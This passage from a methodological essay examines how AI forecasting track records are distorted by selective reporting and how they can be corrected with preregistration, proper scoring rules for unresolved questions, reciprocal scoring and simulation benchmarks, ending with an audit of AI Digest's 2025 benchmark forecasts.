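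LEAP's question about AGI in 2026 avoided part of the problem by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Forecasters still have to predict their colleagues' opinions, but they no longer have to turn their uncertainty into a share of votes. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results defines AGI inconsistently. The main text defines it as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on most non-physical tasks, while a footnote describes it as AI that outperforms the best humans, a higher bar. A reader who relied on the footnote would think that the experts' median date of 2050 referred to more capable AI.

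Summaries can also mislead by omission. LEAP's fifth survey asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In a blog post, the institute called superforecasters the "most bullish" group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) criticised the post for leaving out reservations that appeared in the full report. Several respondents had warned that the human scores dated from 2024, that many questions favoured machines with good access to data, and that with enough AI entries one would eventually win by chance. Some people who predicted an early win for AI thought it wouldn't mean much.

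The complaint is fair, though the blog post did mention that people disputed the significance of such a win. Good Judgment also chose figures to suit its case. It described superforecasters as "almost 50% more accurate" than the nearest AI system on market questions, where the superforecasters scored 0.40 and the AI scored 0.59 (lower is better). The AI's score was almost 50% higher, but it would be equally correct to say the superforecasters' score was about a third lower.

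### Every prediction, or only the loudest

The annual State of AI Report (2026) ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and its authors grade all of them a year later. By 2026 they had graded 69 predictions and counted 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses. This rules out choosing only the successes to grade, but it still leaves a choice of headline:

| Predictions made in | Graded | Hits only | Partials count half | Partials count fully |
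|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8 | 38% | 44% | 50% |
| 2019 | 6 | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| 2025 | 10 | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| All years (2018–2025) | 69 | 48% | 57% | 67% |

Using the authors' own verdicts, a promoter could quote the 83% from 2019 and a critic could quote the 20% from 2025. The score also depends on the subject chosen. In an analysis of the predictions made up to 2024, which gave half credit for partial successes, the authors scored 75% on the AI industry and 38% on geopolitics, although only four predictions were about geopolitics.

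The authors judge their own predictions, but they publish a reason for every verdict so readers can disagree. They argue that a coin toss is the wrong baseline because they mostly predict unusual events. That is reasonable, but they don't say how likely they think each event is, so nobody can test their calibration or tell whether 48% is impressive. They also find that they tend to be wrong about timing rather than direction. In 2023, for example, they predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. They marked this as a miss, but it came true later.

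Other graders choose from everybody's predictions. The AI Forecast Ledger logs "the loudest public predictions about AI", and four of the five settled by September 2026 had failed. A forecast usually becomes famous because it is surprising, and surprising forecasts fail more often than dull ones. Suppose that experts make 900 cautious predictions, of which 90% come true, and 100 dramatic ones, of which 20% do. They are right 83% of the time overall, but a ledger of only the dramatic predictions would show 20%. The 83% isn't a good measure of skill either, since it's easy to be right by predicting that little will change.

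Short deadlines add to the effect. A forecast of a dramatic AI advance next year gets more attention than one for 2045, and if it is wrong, graders can find out much sooner. The most quoted people also include the heads of AI companies, who tended to be too optimistic.

The writer jessicata collects notable AI predictions every year and grades them afterwards. Of the 11 graded predictions about 2025, eight expected too much of AI, one expected too little, one was partly right and one was correct. The correct one came from the sceptic Gary Marcus, who predicted that no AI system would complete more than four of a set of difficult tasks. jessicata calls the collection a convenience sample and points out that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to expect impressive AI.

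The benchmark forecasts in AI Digest's survey were close, and more often too low than too high, but a reader who saw only this list would conclude that forecasters had overestimated AI progress in 2025. The survey and the list covered different questions, so selection may not explain all of the difference.

Graders also have to turn vague remarks into testable predictions. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and urged people to stop training them. The AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a failure because the number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That is good evidence against the advice, but it doesn't show whether AI could read scans better than radiologists by 2021. jessicata marked as false a forecast that gave an OpenAI model a 60% chance of solving a Millennium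 Prize problem in 2025, but a single failure can't refute a 60% forecast. The AI Prophecy Index, a site similar to the Ledger that uses AI to help write its assessments, includes a researcher's view that giving current models more independence is riskier than training larger ones. That view has no date or threshold to grade.

Looking for people who were right has the opposite effect, because a list made afterwards will include lucky guessers. The Ledger's only success is a mild example. Eliezer Yudkowsky had bet the AI researcher Paul Christiano that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The Ledger includes Yudkowsky's forecast but not that of Christiano, who lost the bet. Adding Christiano's forecast would lower the success rate from one in five to one in six.

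### Failures make news too

The best-known organisations that run AI forecasts have publicised their failures. Hiding them would have made experts look too good in the public record. The Forecasting Research Institute reported cases in which participants in XPT and LEAP had underestimated AI, and Epoch AI and its partners did the same for their respondents' revenue forecasts. These organisations may not be typical, however. A group that made bad forecasts and never returned to them would attract little notice, so the visible examples probably overstate how often forecasters admit their mistakes.

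Publishing a failed forecast can also help an organisation's cause. If experts keep underestimating AI, that is a reason to take its risks more seriously and to fund better forecasts. An organisation that holds those views has little to lose by reporting that AI progress exceeded forecasts, but it might be less keen to publicise forecasts that expected too much of AI. XPT's organisers did, however, report that participants had been too optimistic about climate technology.

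Journalists also have reasons to report expert failure. Gizmodo's article first used LEAP's experts to cast doubt on technology executives' predictions, then warned that experts and superforecasters had a poor record on AI. Its example was the Mathematical Olympiad. In 2022, experts had expected AI to win a gold medal in 2030 and superforecasters in 2035, but AI won one in 2025. This was their worst miss among XPT's four main AI results, so citing only this one makes them look worse at forecasting AI than the four results together do.

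Nobody appears to have measured the combined effect of these biases. Self-selection in online surveys has probably made AI experts look somewhat better in recent years, while lists of famous predictions and coverage of the biggest misses probably make forecasters look worse. The early praise for the 2016 survey shows that successes can also get too much attention. But the evidence doesn't show that selection in favour of successes dominates what the public hears about AI forecasts, as Fontanari and colleagues suspect it does for crowds in general.

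## How can a track record be corrected for selection?

Organisers have to make most corrections before anyone knows the outcomes. Readers can discount an inflated score afterwards, but they can't recover questions that nobody published.

### A complete list of questions

The simplest protection against selective reporting is to publish every question with its deadline and grading rules in advance, and later to list each one as resolved, pending or cancelled. Scientists call this preregistration. AI Digest used the same term when it put the questions for its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* online at the end of 2024. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* links to a spreadsheet of all the numerical predictions in the organisation's *AI 2027* scenario and their outcomes, even though AI progress had run at only about 65% of the predicted pace.

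Cancelled questions belong on the list because they can change how accurate the forecasters appear. AI Digest's survey asked for the chance that OpenAI would raise each of four risk ratings. OpenAI then changed its rating system, and Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, expected to cancel the questions on weapons and persuasion. Without those two, the median forecasts would have had a good Brier score of 0.14. The organisers later decided that the weapons rating had risen after all, which worsened the score to 0.26. The persuasion question stayed cancelled, but a grader can still calculate the score for each possible outcome. Over all four questions, it would be 0.28 if the persuasion rating had risen and 0.23 if it hadn't. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, so the cancelled question could determine whether the forecasters did better than that.

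With a fixed list of questions, organisers may have to grade one that no longer means much. The list also can't show whether a group ran five surveys and publicised only one. Detecting that would require a public register of entire surveys and contests, like the registers medical researchers use for trials.

### Baselines and winners

Organisers should also name the baseline in advance, because with hindsight anyone can pick a rule that makes the forecasters look good or bad. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 AI models on rare events in a simulated city. Sixteen models beat a base rate taken from other cities, but none beat a rule that answered 5% every time. The researchers point out that the 5% rule had an unfair advantage, because they had picked questions whose true probability was 5% or less. Naming a baseline early takes almost no effort, but organisers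 can still choose a weak one, so it is safer to name both "no change" and the recent trend.

The inflated scores of winning forecasters need a different remedy, which is to pick forecasters on one set of questions and grade them on another. *ForecastBench* (2024) describes a human comparison group chosen and graded this way. The benchmark's organisers recruited 39 superforecasters based on their past records and gave each of them 20 questions drawn at random from 200, so nobody could choose only easy ones.

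Picking forecasters on half the questions and grading them on the other half requires many resolved questions, which are scarce in AI. If only twenty have resolved, each half has ten, which is too few for either picking or grading. A random split also fails if one event affects both halves. Someone who happened to foresee OpenAI's o3 model would have done well on any half of AI Digest's benchmark questions. Splitting by year is better, and AI Digest's survey for 2026 will allow a fair test of the people who led in 2025.

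If there is no second set, a reader can shrink a winner's lead by multiplying it by the reliability of the scores, and should ask how many forecasters the winner was selected from. The AI Futures Project named three staff who came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, but it included only those who had agreed to be named and did not say how many took part. If thirty had entered and forecast about as well as everyone else, their best three places would have averaged about 13th, 27th and 40th. Such a small organisation is very unlikely to have entered thirty people, but it should still have reported the number.

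### Credit for "not yet"

A complete list still leaves most AI questions pending. Graders who skip them and count only the milestones AI has reached will favour whoever expected everything soon. Medical statisticians have a similar problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Their solution works for any forecast that spreads its probability over the years:

score = ln(probability given to year t), if the event happened in year t

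score = ln(probability given to "not yet"), if it is still pending

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The scores are negative, and those closer to zero are better. Suppose two forecasters, Ada and Ben, predict when AI will reach some milestone.

| AI reaches the milestone | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| In each of years 1 to 5 | 12% | 4% |
| In year 6 | 10% | 4% |
| Later or never | 30% | 76% |

After five years the milestone has still not been reached. Ada had given this outcome a probability of 40% and Ben 80%, so Ada scores ln 0.4 = −0.92 and Ben ln 0.8 = −0.22. A grader who looked only at median dates would mark Ada's as wrong, since it fell in year 5, and could not yet grade Ben's. The scores measure how much the delay counts against Ada. Someone who found the two equally credible at the start should now favour Ben by two to one.

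Ben's lead is provisional. If AI reaches the milestone in year 6, Ada's score becomes ln 0.10 = −2.30 and Ben's becomes ln 0.04 = −3.22, which puts Ada ahead.

The rule doesn't favour people who expect slow progress, even though they do well while nothing happens. Ada beats Ben by 1.10 whenever AI reaches a milestone in the first five years and loses by 0.69 when it doesn't. If Ada's probabilities are right, AI will reach 60% of such milestones in that time, and she will lead by 0.38 on average. If Ben's are right, AI will reach only 20%, and he will lead by 0.33 on average. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they believe.

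*Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) proves that this logarithmic rule is proper and that several common alternatives, including a version of the Brier score, are not. However, *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) extends four standard rules to unfinished cases and proves them proper under conditions that depend on how the forecast divides up time. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) gives a general method, which is to work out what the forecast implies about what a grader can see so far, then apply an ordinary score to that. In Ada and Ben's case, the grader can see whether the milestone came within five years. Ada gave that a 60% chance and Ben gave it 20%, so their Brier scores are 0.36 and 0.04.

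The method assumes that the grading date does not depend on the outcome. A critic violates this assumption by publishing a scorecard the week after a breakthrough or by waiting for a year with little progress. The method also requires probabilities for different years, but many surveys publish only a median date. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gave 0% to what happened gets an infinitely bad score, so one overconfident answer can ruin a long record.

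### Predicting other forecasters

Some questions will never resolve, such as how many lives a policy would have saved if a government had adopted it. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) suggests dividing skilled forecasters into two groups and paying each person for coming close to the other group's median. If the others are skilled and hard-working, the best way to predict their answer should be to work out the right one.

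They tested the incentive on ten questions that would resolve within weeks, on topics such as oil prices, COVID-19 cases and the temperature in Sydney. After exclusions, the sample was 1,284 people recruited online. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups and offered five $100 prizes in each group. The scores below are standardised errors, so lower is better.

| Group | People | How they could win | Median error |
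|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scoring | 423 | Come closest to the outcomes | −0.53 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | Come closest to a panel of superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Control | 433 | Lottery | −0.34 |

The first two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.40), and reciprocal scoring beat the lottery (p = 0.001). Seventeen superforecasters, chosen for their results in an earlier tournament, had the best score, −0.87. So past winners again did well on new questions, although the superforecasters also spent about three times as long on the survey.

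Reciprocal scoring did somewhat worse than ordinary scoring on a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates (−0.51 against −0.61, p = 0.03). The abstract doesn't mention this, but the researchers had preregistered the first measure as their main one, so they didn't pick it for its result. The second measure is also a poor one, because it adds up the squared distance of every percentile from the outcome and so penalises people who honestly give a wide range. The group with ordinary scoring gave narrower ranges on eight of the ten questions, which may explain part of its lead.

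*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) objects that the participants predicted a panel more skilled than themselves, which gave them a stronger reason to be truthful than predicting their equals would have. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about two groups that predict each other.

Karger's team tried that in August 2020 with two groups of about a dozen proven forecasters, who estimated US deaths from COVID-19 with and without 13 policies. The groups ranked the policies' effects for 2020 very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median for deaths in 2020 without any new policy was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Nobody can check the policy estimates this way, and agreement between the groups doesn't show that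 they're accurate.

A simple model explains how agreement and truth can come apart. Let α be how much a forecaster cares about being right and π how much the prize for agreement matters. The forecaster's best answer is then

(α × own estimate + π × expected answer of the others) / (α + π)

A forecaster who expects the others to read the evidence the same way has no reason to misreport their own belief. But if a forecaster thinks an event has a 30% chance, expects the other group to say 10%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about being right, the best answer is (30 + 3 × 10) / 4 = 15%. In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 exercise, seven of the 19 forecasters who replied said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the difference was usually small.

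This is a serious weakness in AI, where skilled forecasters have often been wrong together. Alexander's examples of forecasters underestimating AI include one from the summer of 2026, when the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Reciprocal scoring would have rewarded forecasters for saying 5% and penalised anyone who said 40%. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock still recommend the method in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* for long-range scenarios, which would otherwise usually go unscored. It can reward effort there, but it can't correct a track record for errors that everyone shares.

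### Worlds that can be replayed

Simulations let researchers score forecasts without waiting for real events or relying on a single outcome that may be down to luck. Lee and colleagues run a computer game or a disease model up to some point, describe the situation to an AI model and ask what will happen next. They then rerun the simulation from that point 1,000 times with different random events. If something happens in 60% of the reruns, its true probability is about 60%, and a forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01 however any single rerun ends. The first version of *ForecastBench-Sim* (June 2026) included questions about up to seven future dates in a strategy game but compared each forecast with only one continuation, so luck still affected the scores.

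Replays can also answer conditional questions about how likely one event is if another happens. In the strategy game, the researchers revealed one true fact about the future and asked the models to revise their forecasts. When the fact mattered, the models adjusted their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but by the wrong amount, and on average the revised forecasts were no better than the originals. None of the 24 models beat a base rate that ignored the new fact.

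The numerical forecasts were also worse at longer horizons, with errors more than doubling between 30 and 150 turns ahead. At 150 turns, 56% of outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile, when only 25% should have. The models also forecast too low on historical US measles data, where 82% of outcomes 20 weeks ahead exceeded that percentile. At least for AI forecasters, a good record on short-range, unconditional questions is therefore not a reliable guide to accuracy on long-range or conditional ones. These models saw only a written summary of each world, so some of their error may have been unavoidable, and nobody has given human experts the same test.

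*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tournaments on intermediate AI milestones. It also recommends more conditional questions, because policymakers can't learn from a probability alone whether anything they do would change it.

### An audit: "about right on benchmarks"

The AI Futures Project wrote that the combined forecast in AI Digest's survey for 2025 "was about right on benchmarks". The survey's organisers published enough detail to check this claim thoroughly.

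The question list holds up well because the organisers fixed all 11 questions in advance and accounted for every one. The sentence that contains the claim also includes the errors on revenue and public concern. The organisers disclosed the one conflict of interest. Eli Lifland made forecasts but also decided how the questions resolved and chose the scoring method, and for that reason stayed anonymous on the leaderboard.

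The survey's respondents were volunteers who expected fast progress, so "forecasters" is too broad a term for them. On the same question, the 16 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best normalized score achieved* (2024) expected 0.93 on RE-Bench, compared with the survey's median of 1.1. The outcome was 1.13.

Whether a forecast was "about right" depends on how much change there was to predict. The table compares the median respondent's expected gain with the actual gain, both measured from the scores respondents first saw.

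| Benchmark | Expected gain as a share of actual gain | Problem with the figures |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 94% | The question specified seven tasks, but the result covers five |
| SWE-bench Verified | 127% | Models may have seen the problems in training |
| Cybench | 57% | The starting score was 10 points too low |
| OSWorld | 74% | Most of the tasks changed during the year |
| FrontierMath | 98% | Different testers measured o3's early score and the outcome |

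The survey listed the best Cybench score so far as 35%, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that a US government institute had already measured 45%. If respondents had added the same 27 points to 45%, they would have forecast 72% and halved their error. On SWE-bench Verified, o3's announced score of 71.7% was the best of five attempts and didn't count under the survey's rules. The best eligible score in December 2024 was 62%, so the forecast of 88% beat a "no change" forecast by more than it first appeared to.

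Nobody named a trend baseline in advance, but *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) came out within weeks of the survey's close and can serve as one. It extrapolated to January 2026 under two assumptions about how much effort developers would put into getting the best performance from their models. Its high-effort forecasts, 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench, were slightly closer to the outcomes than the survey's. Its low-effort forecasts, 54% and 55%, were much further off. Its only forecast for RE-Bench, 0.73, was far too low. A grader who chose between these versions today could make the survey's respondents beat the baseline on all three benchmarks or lose to it on two.

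The five results are also related. Epoch AI notes that models that do well on one of these benchmarks tend to do well on the others. If the forecasters' errors had a correlation of 0.5, five questions would carry as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The real correlation may be lower, since the forecast was too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench and OSWorld, but five errors from one year are too few to tell.

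Some outcomes changed after the forecasts had been judged. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast "fairly close", then corrected the outcome and kept those words. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advised people to use a different test because of contamination, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed". Respondents were asked to predict a score, so their SWE-bench forecast is no less accurate, but it is weaker evidence that they understood how good AI would become at programming.

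A corrected claim would be that the median respondent, in a group that expected fast progress, was very close on two benchmarks, somewhat high on a third and clearly too low on the other two. These forecasts were better than assuming no change, but not clearly better than extending the trend.
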